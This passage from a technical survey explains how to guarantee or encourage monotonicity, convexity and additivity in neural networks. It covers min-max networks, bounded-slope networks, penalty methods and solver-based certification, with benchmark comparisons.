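where W holds the weights, b the added constants and σ is the activation. If no input falls and at least one rises, then no entry of Wx + b falls, because the weights are non-negative. If σ never decreases, no entry of h falls either. The same argument applies to the next layer, whose inputs are the entries of h, and so on to the output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) writes this out as a proof by induction and keeps the weights non-negative by squaring unrestricted numbers. Exponentials and absolute values work as well. The constants in b can have any sign.

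Often the output should be monotonic in only some of the inputs. In *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) let the designer mark each input as increasing, decreasing or free. In the first layer, the weights on an increasing input are non-negative, those on a decreasing input are non-positive, and those on a free input are unrestricted. The weights in all later layers must be non-negative, since a unit in a later layer may depend on any of the inputs.

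The choice of σ creates a problem. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), or something similar. ReLU is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Each first-layer unit is therefore a convex function of the network's inputs. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function, because ReLU is convex and never decreases. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the whole network is convex, as Sartor and colleagues explain. This holds whatever the signs of the first-layer weights, so the network is convex in the free inputs too.

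A convex function of one input can't level off after it has risen. Suppose a car in fair condition is worth €1,000 more than one in poor condition, and good condition adds nothing further. The premiums for the three grades are then €0, €1,000 and €1,000. A convex function's middle value is at most the average of the outer two. If a convex network's error on each premium is at most e euros, its middle value is at least 1,000 − e and the average of its outer values is at most 500 + e, so e must be at least 250, however many units or layers the network has. Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same limitation on the function x³ between −1 and 1, which is concave for negative x. Going from 2 to 32 hidden units hardly improved the fit.

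Bounded activations avoid the problem. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, is convex on the left and concave on the right, and Hennie Daniels and Marina Velikova proved in 2010 that non-negative networks of sigmoids can approximate any continuous monotonic function, given as many hidden layers as inputs. But such networks are difficult to train. The outputs of the first sigmoid layer are all positive, so with non-negative weights they cannot cancel, and the next layer receives large positive numbers. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so the optimiser gets hardly any signal about how to change the weights. In untrained networks with ten hidden layers of 128 units, Sartor and colleagues measured an average gradient of about 0.001 with sigmoids and about 3,300 with ReLU. The ReLU gradient is so large because, without cancellation, the numbers grow from layer to layer. *Hidden Monotonicity*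 (2026) deals with this growth by starting from very small weights.

### Minima of maxima

Sill (1998), in *Monotonic Networks*, had found another way to get functions that level off. The first layer of a min-max network computes linear functions of the inputs and divides them into groups. Each group outputs its largest member, and the network outputs the smallest of the group results:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x − tₖⱼ).

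If all the weights wₖⱼ are positive, every linear function rises with every input, and taking a maximum or a minimum preserves this. The maxima create the convex parts of the surface, and the minimum creates the concave parts. For the three grades of condition, numbered 0, 1 and 2, two groups with one member each are enough, because min(1000x, 1000) gives exactly €0, €1,000 and €1,000. Sill writes each weight as an exponential, so a weight can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

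Sill also proves that these networks can approximate any monotonic function with bounded slopes. The proof uses a fine grid over the inputs, with a separate group for each grid point. Each group contains a constant, equal to the target's value at that grid point, and one steep function per input. Once an input exceeds its value at the grid point by a full grid step, its steep function makes the group's value too large to be the minimum. At any x, the minimum across groups therefore lies between the target's values at the grid points just below and just above x. The target's value at x also lies between these two values, which converge as the grid gets finer.

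Sill compared models that predicted the credit ratings of 196 corporate bonds from ten financial ratios. Averaged over 200 random splits, the squared test error was 3.43 for the best min-max network, 4.09 for a linear model and 3.77 for the best standard network. The firm that supplied the data didn't disclose what the ratios meant, so Sill took the direction of each effect from the signs of the linear model's coefficients.

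Min-max networks are also hard to train, because only one linear function determines the output for each example and the gradient for all the others is zero. Igel (2023), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth, strictly increasing versions, so that every linear function receives some gradient. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) modifies the min-max design by inserting a small monotonic network between each maximum and the final minimum.

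### Activations that bend both ways

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the ordinary layered network and change its activations. They derive two more functions from ReLU. The first is its reflection, −ReLU(−z) = min(0, z), which is concave, and the second limits z to the range from −1 to 1. Each layer uses all three functions, on different units. None of them decreases, so the proof for non-negative weights still applies. The change adds no parameters. The proof that these networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function uses only the bounded units, but in practice, networks with mostly unbounded units trained more easily and gave better results.

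Sartor and colleagues show that the bounded units are unnecessary. It is enough that the layers alternate between an activation that levels off on the left, such as ReLU, and one that levels off on the right, such as its reflection. Applying one after the other gives

ReLU(min(0, αz) + 1),

which is 1 for all z ≥ 0 and falls to 0 just below zero. As α grows, this approaches a sudden step, and one can build any monotonic function from steps.

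They prove that four layers of non-negative weights with alternating activations can fit any finite set of points from a monotonic function with any number of inputs. In the proof, the first layer divides the input space with planes, and the second combines the resulting half-spaces into regions. The third has one unit for each data point, which switches on for exactly those data points where the target is at least as high as at its own point. The last layer adds up the increases in the target from each data point to the next higher one. These increases are never negative, so the weights don't need to be either.

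The theorem also applies to networks whose weights are all zero or negative. Each layer reverses the direction of the effect, so a network with an even number of layers is monotonic. Moving the minus signs from the weights into the activations turns every other ReLU into its reflection, which gives the alternation the theorem requires. Four layers of non-positive weights with plain ReLU can therefore approximate any monotonic function, whereas non-negative weights with ReLU give only convex ones.

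Non-positive weights are still awkward to train, because with positive inputs and constants of zero the first layer outputs nothing but zeros. Sartor and colleagues therefore drop the restriction on signs altogether. They split the weight matrix into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻ and compute

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

The layer multiplies σ(x), which rises with x, by non-negative weights, and σ(−x), which falls with x, by non-positive weights. Neither product can decrease as x increases, so the layer is monotonic for every W and the optimiser can change W freely. With ReLU, a positive weight w contributes w · max(0, x), which is convex, and a negative one contributes |w| · min(0, x), which is concave. Training therefore determines whether each connection is convex or concave, whereas Runje and Shankaranarayana have to choose this in advance for each unit.

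### Bounded slopes

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, need no sign constraints and no monotonic activations. They start with a network g that can rise and fall but whose slope in each input always lies between −λ and λ. (This λ is a bound on slopes and has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) Then they add λ times the sum of the inputs in which the result should be monotonic:

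f(x) = g(x) + λ · Σ xᵢ, with the sum over the monotonic inputs.

Raise one of these inputs by an amount h. The value of g falls by at most λh, and the added term rises by exactly λh, so f can't fall. In terms of slopes,

∂f/∂xᵢ = ∂g/∂xᵢ + λ,

which lies between 0 and 2λ. For the other inputs the added term is absent, and the slope can have either sign.

Limiting how much each layer can magnify a change in its inputs bounds the slopes of g. If the activations don't magnify changes, the slopes of the whole network are at most the product of the layers' maximum magnification factors. Nolte and colleagues rescale the weights when they are too large, which keeps this product at or below λ.

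Nolte and colleagues measure the change in the inputs by summing the absolute changes, which limits the size of g's slope in each input separately to λ. Straight-line distance would instead limit the combined length of all the slopes to λ, so f could not be flat in two monotonic inputs at once. That would require g to have a slope of −λ in both, and the combined length of these slopes is √2 · λ.

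The choice of activation matters too. To reproduce the three premiums for a car's condition, take λ = 500 and

g(x) = 500 − 500 · |x − 1|.

Adding 500x gives €0, €1,000 and €1,000. The function g first rises and then falls, always at the steepest slope allowed, and ReLU networks with bounded weights can't fit this shape. Nolte and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the numbers within small groups, so it passes on every change at full size.

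The upper limit of 2λ also guarantees that a small error in an input can change the output only by a limited amount. The network cannot represent a function with slopes steeper than this limit, so the designer has to choose λ large enough.

The method was developed for LHCb, an experiment at the CERN particle accelerator near Geneva, which must decide in real time which particle collisions to record. The physicists look for heavy particles, which travel a measurable distance before they decay, and they want a longer distance always to count in favour of keeping a collision. In a simplified version of the task, an unrestricted network rejected candidates that had travelled very long distances. The monotonic network kept nearly the same share of particles across all but the shortest lifetimes, though it kept a few per cent fewer particles overall. LHCb adopted the method for its live data.

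### How accurate the guaranteed networks are

Sartor and colleagues compared their network with earlier ones on five public datasets. The tasks are to predict whether a defendant will reoffend (COMPAS), how many comments a blog post will get, whether a borrower will default, how many miles per gallon a car gets, and whether a patient has heart disease.

| Method | COMPAS (accuracy) | Blog comments (error) | Loan default (accuracy) | Miles per gallon (squared error) | Heart disease (accuracy) |
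|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2% |
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1% | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75 ± 4% |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1% |
| Mixed activations (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.3 ± 0.1% | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0% |
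| Bounded slopes (Nolte and colleagues) | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90 ± 2% |
| Switching activations (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1% |

The newest network has the best or joint best result on every dataset, but most of its leads are small, and the clearest is on heart disease. The scalable monotonic network of Kim and Lee (2024), which is not in the table above, came within 0.001 of the newest network's result on blog comments and within 0.10 on miles per gallon.

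The error margins are not all comparable. The row for mixed activations repeats figures from Runje and Shankaranarayana, who averaged the best five of ten runs, which makes a method look more accurate and more stable than it is. The plain sigmoid network, the oldest idea in the table, matches those figures almost exactly on four of the five datasets. In Runje and Shankaranarayana's own comparison, a network listed under the same name reached only 67.3% on COMPAS. This two-point difference between versions of one method is larger than most differences between methods, so tuning may matter as much as the choice of construction.

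The newer constructions need far fewer parameters than lattices. To predict loan defaults, Runje and Shankaranarayana used 177 parameters, compared with 29,949 for the deep lattice network. Nolte and colleagues used 37 on COMPAS. These results don't show how much performance is lost by requiring monotonicity, since the comparison includes no unrestricted neural network.

### Convexity and diminishing returns

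The same methods can guarantee other shapes. Consider how a lattice depends on one input while all the others stay fixed. With only two grid points per input, this dependence is a straight line, so a condition on curvature needs at least three. If θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … are the values along any grid line in the direction of that input, with equal spacing, the conditions are:

| Shape in the chosen input | Condition on neighbouring values |
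|---|---|
| Monotonic | θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ ≥ 0 |
| Convex | θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ ≥ θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁ |
| Diminishing returns | θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ ≥ 0 and θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ ≤ θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁ |

The premiums of €0, €1,000 and €1,000 have diminishing returns, since the increases are €1,000 and then €0. Conditions like this are linear inequalities in the grid values, which Gupta and colleagues' training method accepts. They also hold between the grid lines, because interpolation only averages the values on those lines. Each condition constrains one input at a time, so a function such as x₁x₂ can be convex in each input separately without being convex along every diagonal.

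With non-negative weights, ReLU networks can only represent convex functions, which is useful when a designer knows that an effect is convex. Any network with such weights and only convex activations guarantees this shape, while one with only concave activations guarantees diminishing returns in the inputs that increase its output. Runje and Shankaranarayana give each monotonic input its own first layer, so the designer can choose the shape separately for each.

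## What can go wrong when the structure is only a penalty?

Lattices and sign-constrained networks rule out violations before training starts. Training with a penalty may remove a violation or only shrink it, depending on both the form and the weight of the penalty.

### An interaction that never quite disappears

Suppose that two inputs vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and that the target is

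y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

The last term is an interaction. A designer who would like an additive model fits

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + w·x₁x₂

and penalises w. At any point the model is off by (1 − w)x₁x₂. The average of x² between −1 and 1 is 1/3, so the average of x₁²x₂² is 1/9 and the mean squared error is (1 − w)²/9. With a squared penalty, the optimiser minimises

(1 − w)²/9 + λw²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives w = 1/(1 + 9λ), which is positive for every finite λ. With the absolute value of w in place of w², the minimum lies at w = 1 − 4.5λ until λ reaches 2/9, and at exactly zero from there on.

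| λ | w with the squared penalty | w with the absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 2/9 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0 |

Whether a penalty keeps w at zero depends on how it behaves close to zero. Moving w from 0 to 0.01 lowers the squared error by about 0.0022. At λ = 1, a squared penalty adds 0.0001 for this move, so the total loss falls. With an absolute penalty, the move adds 0.01 and the total loss rises. A squared penalty is flat at zero, so some small move away from zero lowers the total loss however large λ is.

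In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the strict requirement. The penalty max(0, s) on the slope of the car-price line was exact, and the line became flat at λ = 4. Squaring that penalty would have given a slope of 4/(1 + 2λ), so at λ = 4 the price would still have risen by about €44 per 10,000 km.

Even with an exact penalty, the threshold depends on the data. If the true interaction had a coefficient of 3 instead of 1, the threshold would be 2/3, and λ = 2/9 would leave w = 2. If the coefficient stayed at 1 but both inputs ranged from −2 to 2, the threshold would be sixteen times the original, about 3.6. So a designer who doesn't know the size of the interaction can't know beforehand whether λ is large enough.

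In this model, anyone can read w and delete the term if it is small. Splines have a similar advantage, because a finite list of coefficients determines the curve. For monotonic splines, *A Unified Framework of Constrained Regression* (2014) describes a squared penalty on neighbouring coefficients that are out of order, with a weight such as 10⁶. In the example above, that weight would leave an interaction of about one ten-millionth. A deep network has no single parameter for the interaction between age and mileage, so a penalty usually has to be computed from the network's outputs or slopes at particular inputs.

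### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue against using a fixed penalty for a requirement that must be met. They say that there may be no penalty weight λ that gives the right solution, that tuning λ takes a lot of work, and that a penalty allows the requirement to be traded off against other objectives.

A small example shows how a penalty can miss the solution to a constrained problem. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The cosine falls as x grows, so the best permitted point is π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. If we instead minimise the weighted sum cos x + c · sin x, no value of c gives π/6, because the curve bends downwards and its lowest point is always at an end of the interval. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is much lower than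 it had to be.

The calculation is right, but its penalty grows with sin x even below the limit. With a penalty on the excess alone, c · max(0, sin x − 0.5), the minimum is at π/6 for every c above √3, or about 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their critique. Such penalties include the usual monotonicity penalty and a penalty on the absolute size of an interaction, where the target is zero and any other size is a violation. The argument is therefore strongest for budgets, such as "at most half of the weights may be nonzero". With either kind of penalty, though, the penalised objective is still lower at the endpoint π/2 than at the points next to it, so an optimiser that starts close to π/2 and moves downhill in small steps will end up there.

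To show how much work tuning takes, Ramirez and colleagues set out to train a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. They tried a low and a high penalty coefficient, then halved the range between them (on a logarithmic scale) five times, for a total of seven training runs. The last run left 50.5% of the weights active, slightly over the limit but within the tolerance of one percentage point. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues had already complained about this kind of trial and error in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*.

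Accuracy on the training examples was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, and the network with 25.3% of its weights active did as well as the one with 84.5%. The experiment therefore does not show that a badly chosen coefficient harms accuracy. A designer who only needed less than 50% of the weights to be active could have stopped at that first high coefficient.

The other experiment by Ramirez and colleagues is more convincing. A linear classifier had to assign one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty fixed penalty coefficients between 0 and 100, and none came close to the target. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75% but lowered the accuracy to 74%. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training reached 70% with an accuracy of 84%, and did so for fifteen of twenty settings of its step size. It settled on a coefficient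 of 1.83. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable fixed value, so the adaptive method's only advantage may have been avoiding that search.

A penalty makes a requirement negotiable by definition, as the two car sales showed. Ramirez and colleagues add that people find it easier to relax or obscure a requirement that they check only after training. This claim about how organisations behave is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it. They recommend enforcing a requirement directly wherever the problem has a suitable structure, and they list specialised architectures as one way to do so.

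### Slopes at chosen points

A program can compute a network's slope in any input at any given point. Akhil Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, use this for what they call a point-wise loss. For each training example xᵢ they add up the slopes in all the inputs that should be monotonic, and they penalise the total if it is negative:

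V = Σᵢ max(0, −Σⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ(xᵢ)).

Adding the slopes before applying the maximum lets positive and negative slopes cancel. If a predicted income has a slope of +3 in education and −2 in working hours, the total is +1 and the penalty is zero, although the prediction falls as working hours rise. Applying the maximum to each slope separately avoids this.

No choice of formula covers the inputs between the chosen points. Take the function

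f(x) = x/2 + sin(2πx)/(2π),

whose slope is 1/2 + cos(2πx). At every whole number the slope is 1.5, and from each whole number to the next the function rises by 0.5. A penalty on the slopes at whole numbers is zero, and so is a penalty on pairs of whole numbers that are out of order. Yet the function falls over the middle third of every interval.

With one input, a designer can use more points. If the slope is at least the safety margin ε at every chosen point and can't change by more than ε between any input and the nearest chosen point, it is not negative anywhere in the range. But covering a domain this way takes a grid that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Five points per input make 25 points for two inputs, about 9.8 million for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty.

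The points where slopes are penalised cannot cover a high-dimensional input space, so it matters where they lie. *Monotonicity Regularization* (Monteiro et al., 2022) shows that the choice of points determines where the network ends up monotonic, and that with earlier penalties this was only a small part of the input space. Penalising slopes only at the training examples leaves the rest of the space unchecked. Uniformly random points help little near the data, because with so many dimensions hardly any of them lie close to a real example. Monteiro and colleagues therefore use mixtures of training examples and random points, which spreads the penalty more widely, though still over finitely many points.

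Akhil Gupta and colleagues compared their penalty with deep lattice networks on two datasets. One task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other was to predict whether an airline passenger buys an extra at a given price. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). To measure monotonicity, they took each example, varied one input over its observed range with all others fixed, and counted the examples for which the output never moved in the wrong direction.

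| Model | Income, area under curve | Income, monotonic examples | Airline, area under curve | Airline, monotonic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 0.917 | 100% | 0.708 | 100% |
| Network with penalty | 0.908 | 85.6% | 0.722 | 98.5% |

Akhil Gupta and colleagues describe the results as comparable. That is fair for accuracy, and nearly fair for monotonicity on the airline data. On the income data, however, predictions for about one person in seven moved in the wrong direction at some point, which is a poor result if the direction was required.

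They also report much shorter training times, such as 1,375 seconds on the airline data against 7,770 for the largest lattice network they tried. But the smallest lattice network took 277 seconds and had slightly better accuracy, 0.709.

Some monotonicity penalties do not measure monotonicity. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) sorts a batch of examples by the network's prediction and fits a straight line to the predictions for each monotonic input. It then penalises the network wherever the prediction rises by less than the line does from one example to the next, even though consecutive examples generally differ in every input. If a car's value is newness plus condition, a car with newness 0.2 and condition 0.9 gets 1.1, and one with newness 0.9 and condition 0.3 gets 1.2. If the line for newness has a slope of 1, it rises by 0.7 between the two cars while the prediction rises by only 0.1,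 so this monotonic function incurs a penalty. If instead two cars differ only in newness and the network values the newer one lower, the newer car comes first in the sorted batch. The line then falls while the prediction rises, so a real violation incurs no penalty.

Salim and colleagues report that their penalty improves predictions. It may well do so by keeping the network close to a simple trend. But they tuned λ over six values, including zero, so the best setting could hardly do worse than no penalty.

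### Equalities and inequalities

Additivity and sparsity are equality constraints because they require an interaction or a weight to be exactly zero. In the example with one interaction coefficient, only w = 0 gives an additive model. Monotonicity is an inequality constraint, so it allows any value on one side of a boundary. For the straight line through the two car sales, half of all slopes are acceptable.

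*Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint from July, proves a general result about equality constraints, such as the requirement that a network's outputs sum to 1 for every input. If the architecture doesn't enforce the equality, then among the weight settings that fit the training data exactly, those that satisfy it for every input have measure zero. A random draw from the settings that fit the data would find one with probability zero, just as a random point in a square has probability zero of lying on a given line.

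The proof relies on analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. On a connected domain, such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. At a given input outside the training data, the amount by which the network breaks the equality is an analytic function of the weights. Some weight settings that fit the training data break the equality at that input, because a network with enough weights can fit one more point with any output, including a wrong one. The amount is therefore zero only on a set of measure zero, which contains every setting that satisfies the equality for all inputs.

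This argument needs strong assumptions. The activations must be analytic, which includes the sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) but excludes ReLU itself. The network must fit the training data perfectly, and the weight settings that do so must form one connected piece, although the preprint cites datasets for which they don't. The equality must also apply to each input separately. Finally, the theorem covers only exact equality. A network whose outputs always summed to between 0.999 and 1.001 could violate the equality almost everywhere without causing any practical problem.

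Additivity falls outside the theorem, since it relates the outputs for different inputs, but a similar argument works. For an additive function with no link function,

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′) = 0.

In a network with analytic activations whose layers mix the inputs freely, the left side is an analytic function of the weights and is not zero for all weights. So the weight settings that make the network additive have measure zero, whether or not they fit any data.

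The preprint concludes that if a network is trained on the task loss alone, gradient descent, the usual method of taking small downhill steps, almost surely ends at weights that violate the equality. This is the weakest step in its argument. The weights that satisfy the equality form a set of measure zero, but such a set can still contain the minimum, as it does when the absolute penalty puts the minimum exactly at w = 0. The preprint proves that, with probability one, no finite number of steps reaches a set of measure zero. However, the steps can still converge to a point they never reach. For example, gradient descent on w² with small steps never reaches zero from any other starting point, but it converges to zero. For the limit, the preprint refers to a standard argument about saddle points without working it out.

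Strict monotonicity can hold on an open set of weights, meaning that any small enough change to the weights preserves it. Take a network with smooth activations whose slope in the chosen input is at least 0.1 everywhere on a closed, bounded domain. The slopes depend continuously on the weights, so a small enough change to the weights moves every slope by at most 0.05 and leaves it positive. The network is therefore surrounded by a region of monotonic networks, which training can enter even if the architecture doesn't enforce monotonicity. The safety margin ε in a penalty steers the optimiser towards the inside of such regions. A network whose function is flat somewhere, like the price premium that levels off at €1,000, has no such region around it, because a tiny change in the weights may tilt the flat part the wrong way.

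A penalised network may be monotonic for every input, but its designer has no proof that it is. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) identifies this lack of proof as the weakness of soft constraints. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) adds a margin to the penalty and still verifies the network separately. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) raises the penalty until verification succeeds.

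### A penalty on the size of a decision tree

Penalties can also encourage properties that no known layer provides. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) wanted deep networks whose predictions a doctor could retrace by hand. A doctor can do this with a small decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore penalise a network more heavily when a larger tree is needed to imitate it.

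Wu and colleagues record the network's yes-or-no predictions on a set of training inputs and train a decision tree to reproduce them. The penalty is the tree's average path length, meaning the average number of decisions needed to classify an example. It has no usable gradient, because a small change in a weight either leaves the tree unchanged or alters it abruptly. They therefore train another small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights, typically using 50 to 100 weight settings for which they have computed the true value. Because the main network keeps changing, they retrain the estimator from time to time on recent settings.

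The tree penalty worked better than ordinary penalties on weight size. On artificial data, networks with the tree penalty reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.9 with an average of 10 questions, while networks with ordinary penalties needed more than 25. For patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the tree penalty raised the area under the curve by between 0.05 and 0.1 when the trees used 2 to 10 questions. Decision trees trained directly on the data were usually less accurate than the penalised networks for the same number of questions.

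A low penalty, however, means only that the tree approximating the network is estimated to be small. It does not measure how often the tree and the network disagree. Across twelve prediction tasks, they agreed on between 81% and 93% of the test examples, with the lowest agreement for deaths in hospital. A sepsis specialist found that the tree for this outcome assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to others with it. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue to what the network had learned from incomplete data. But the tree and the network disagreed on about one example in five for this outcome, so the odd branches might equally be a fault of the tree.

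Sometimes no single small tree closely approximates an accurate network. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) address such cases in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. Experts divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and other patients in intensive care, and training penalises the size of a separate tree for each region.

### When a penalty is the better choice

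A designer can penalise almost anything that a program can measure or estimate, such as tree size, in any architecture. Training is also often easier than with built-in constraints, because the architecture, the optimiser and most of the code stay the same, and the designer avoids problems such as the vanishing gradients of non-negative sigmoid networks.

In *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Nguyen and Tique (2024) tried the same monotonicity condition as a built-in constraint and as a penalty. Their network predicts how the temperature of a lecture hall responds to the air supply, and the condition is that warmer supply air should never make the room colder. Because the network outputs the slopes of this response directly, they could build the condition in by passing the relevant slope through a ReLU, or encourage it by penalizing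 negative values. They trained on 180 measurements between 68 and 73 °F and tested on 100 between 73 and 76 °F.

| Version | Error one step ahead (°F) | Error five steps ahead (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.212 | 0.727 |
| Built in | 0.140 | 0.266 |
| Penalty | 0.127 | 0.272 |

Using either form was much better than using neither, and the difference between the two is small given that the test covered only one room. Nguyen and Tique did not report how often the penalised network violated the condition, so the comparison covers only accuracy.

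Akhil Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Márquez-Neila and others in which soft constraints gave better results than hard ones. The optimiser had to meet those hard constraints during training, so the result is weak evidence about architectures that satisfy a constraint automatically.

The strongest reason to prefer a penalty is that the designer may be wrong about the structure. In the example with x₁x₂, a model with built-in additivity has a mean squared error of at least 0.111. The squared penalty with λ = 0.1 keeps about half of the interaction and lowers the error to 0.025. Salim and colleagues added random bumps to the rising curves in their artificial data to imitate trends that hold overall but not everywhere. A built-in monotonicity constraint would flatten every dip in such a curve.

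It can be hard to tell whether a belief is wrong, though. Akhil Gupta and colleagues suggest that income may not always rise with education, because the correlation between the two in their data is only 0.33, and that the lattice network therefore ignores real signals. But a correlation of 0.33 would also be unsurprising if average income always rose with education and many other things affected income too. The cars raise the same uncertainty. Some vintage cars do gain value with age, and a penalised model can learn this from enough sales, but with a small λ it will also learn from unrepresentative sales, such as the one to the buyer who was in a hurry.

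## Can a network trained with a penalty be given a guarantee afterwards?

After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is a single function. That function is either monotonic on a given domain or not, and for a small ReLU network, a solver can determine which.

### Searching for the worst slope

In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Xingchao Liu and colleagues start with a single hidden layer of ReLU units,

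f(x) = Σ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

At any input, a hidden unit is either on and contributes aᵢ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), or off and contributes nothing. Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The slope in input ℓ is then

∂f/∂x_ℓ = Σ zᵢ aᵢ wᵢℓ.

The slope can take only finitely many values, one for each pattern of units that are on. If the smallest of them is not negative, the network is monotonic in that input. But 100 units have about 10³⁰ patterns, and many of these occur for no input at all, so the solver has to know which patterns are possible. Two inequalities per unit provide this:

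wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ),

where uᵢ and lᵢ are the largest and smallest values of wᵢ · x + bᵢ on the domain. A positive wᵢ · x + bᵢ rules out zᵢ = 0, and a negative one rules out zᵢ = 1. Everything is linear except that each zᵢ must be 0 or 1. Finding the worst slope is therefore a mixed-integer linear programme, a type of problem for which powerful general solvers exist.

The price premium that levels off at €1,000 makes a small example. For condition grades x between 0 and 2, a network can compute it as

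f(x) = 1000 · ReLU(x) − 1000 · ReLU(x − 1),

with slope 1000(z₁ − z₂). The solver begins by allowing fractions for z₁ and z₂, which makes the problem easy. The smallest slope is then −500, at x = 1 with z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 1. Since no unit can be half on, −500 is only a lower bound on the worst slope and settles nothing. The solver now splits the problem in two. If z₁ = 0, the inequalities force x = 0 and z₂ = 0, so the slope is 0. If z₁ = 1, the slope is at least 0 because z₂ is at most 1. This covers every case, so the network is monotonic.

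A check of the signs alone would have rejected this network because of the −1000. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotonic input to the output had a negative product of weights.

Plots can't replace the solver. Liu and colleagues used a penalty to train a network on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. For one defendant, the curves for all four monotonic features looked right, but lowering several of these features together raised the predicted risk.

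For a network with 100 hidden units, the proof took less than four seconds on a machine with 48 cores. Liu and colleagues considered about 1,000 yes-or-no variables too many to solve for exactly, but a solver can stop early if its lower bound reaches zero.

### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, the slope is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. Keeping the problem linear requires a separate yes-or-no variable for each path. Three hidden layers of 20 units have 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues expected that the solvers of 2020 could not handle such a network within an hour.

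They therefore divide the network into blocks of two layers and prove that each block is monotonic. This is enough to show that the whole network is monotonic, for the same reason as in a deep lattice network, where every layer is monotonic. It isn't necessary, because if one block computes −x and the next reverses the sign back, the whole network is monotonic but both blocks fail the test. So training penalises violations in each block separately, which steers the optimiser towards networks that the solver can certify.

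In the output layer of each block, half of the units have no connection to the monotonic inputs, so they can respond freely to the inputs that may act in either direction. Removing these connections is a small built-in constraint, although Liu and colleagues present their method as needing no special architecture.

### Raising the penalty until the proof succeeds

Training starts with λ = 1 and penalises the squares of negative slopes at 1,024 random points, which change at every step. If the solver then finds a negative slope anywhere, Liu and colleagues multiply λ by ten and train again. This loop is not guaranteed to end, but any network that passes the check is proved to have no negative slopes. With the plain squared penalty, the worst slope always ended up slightly below zero, as expected with a penalty that is flat at zero, so they included a small constant in the penalty.

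They compared the certified networks with other monotonic models on four datasets. The numbers of parameters are in brackets.

| | COMPAS (accuracy) | Blog comments (error) | Loan default (accuracy) | Chest X-ray (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 13, of which 4 monotonic | 276, of which 8 monotonic | 28, of which 5 monotonic | an image and 4 others, of which 2 monotonic |
| Certified network | 68.8% (23,112) | 0.158 (8,492) | 65.2% (8,502) | 66.3% (12,792) |
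| Deep lattice network | 67.9% (31,403) | 0.161 (27,903) | 65.1% (29,949) | 65.4% (39,949) |
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% (23,112) | 0.168 (8,492) | 65.1% (8,502) | 64.7% (12,792) |
| Boosted trees (monotonic XGBoost) | 68.5% | 0.176 | 63.7% | 64.4% |

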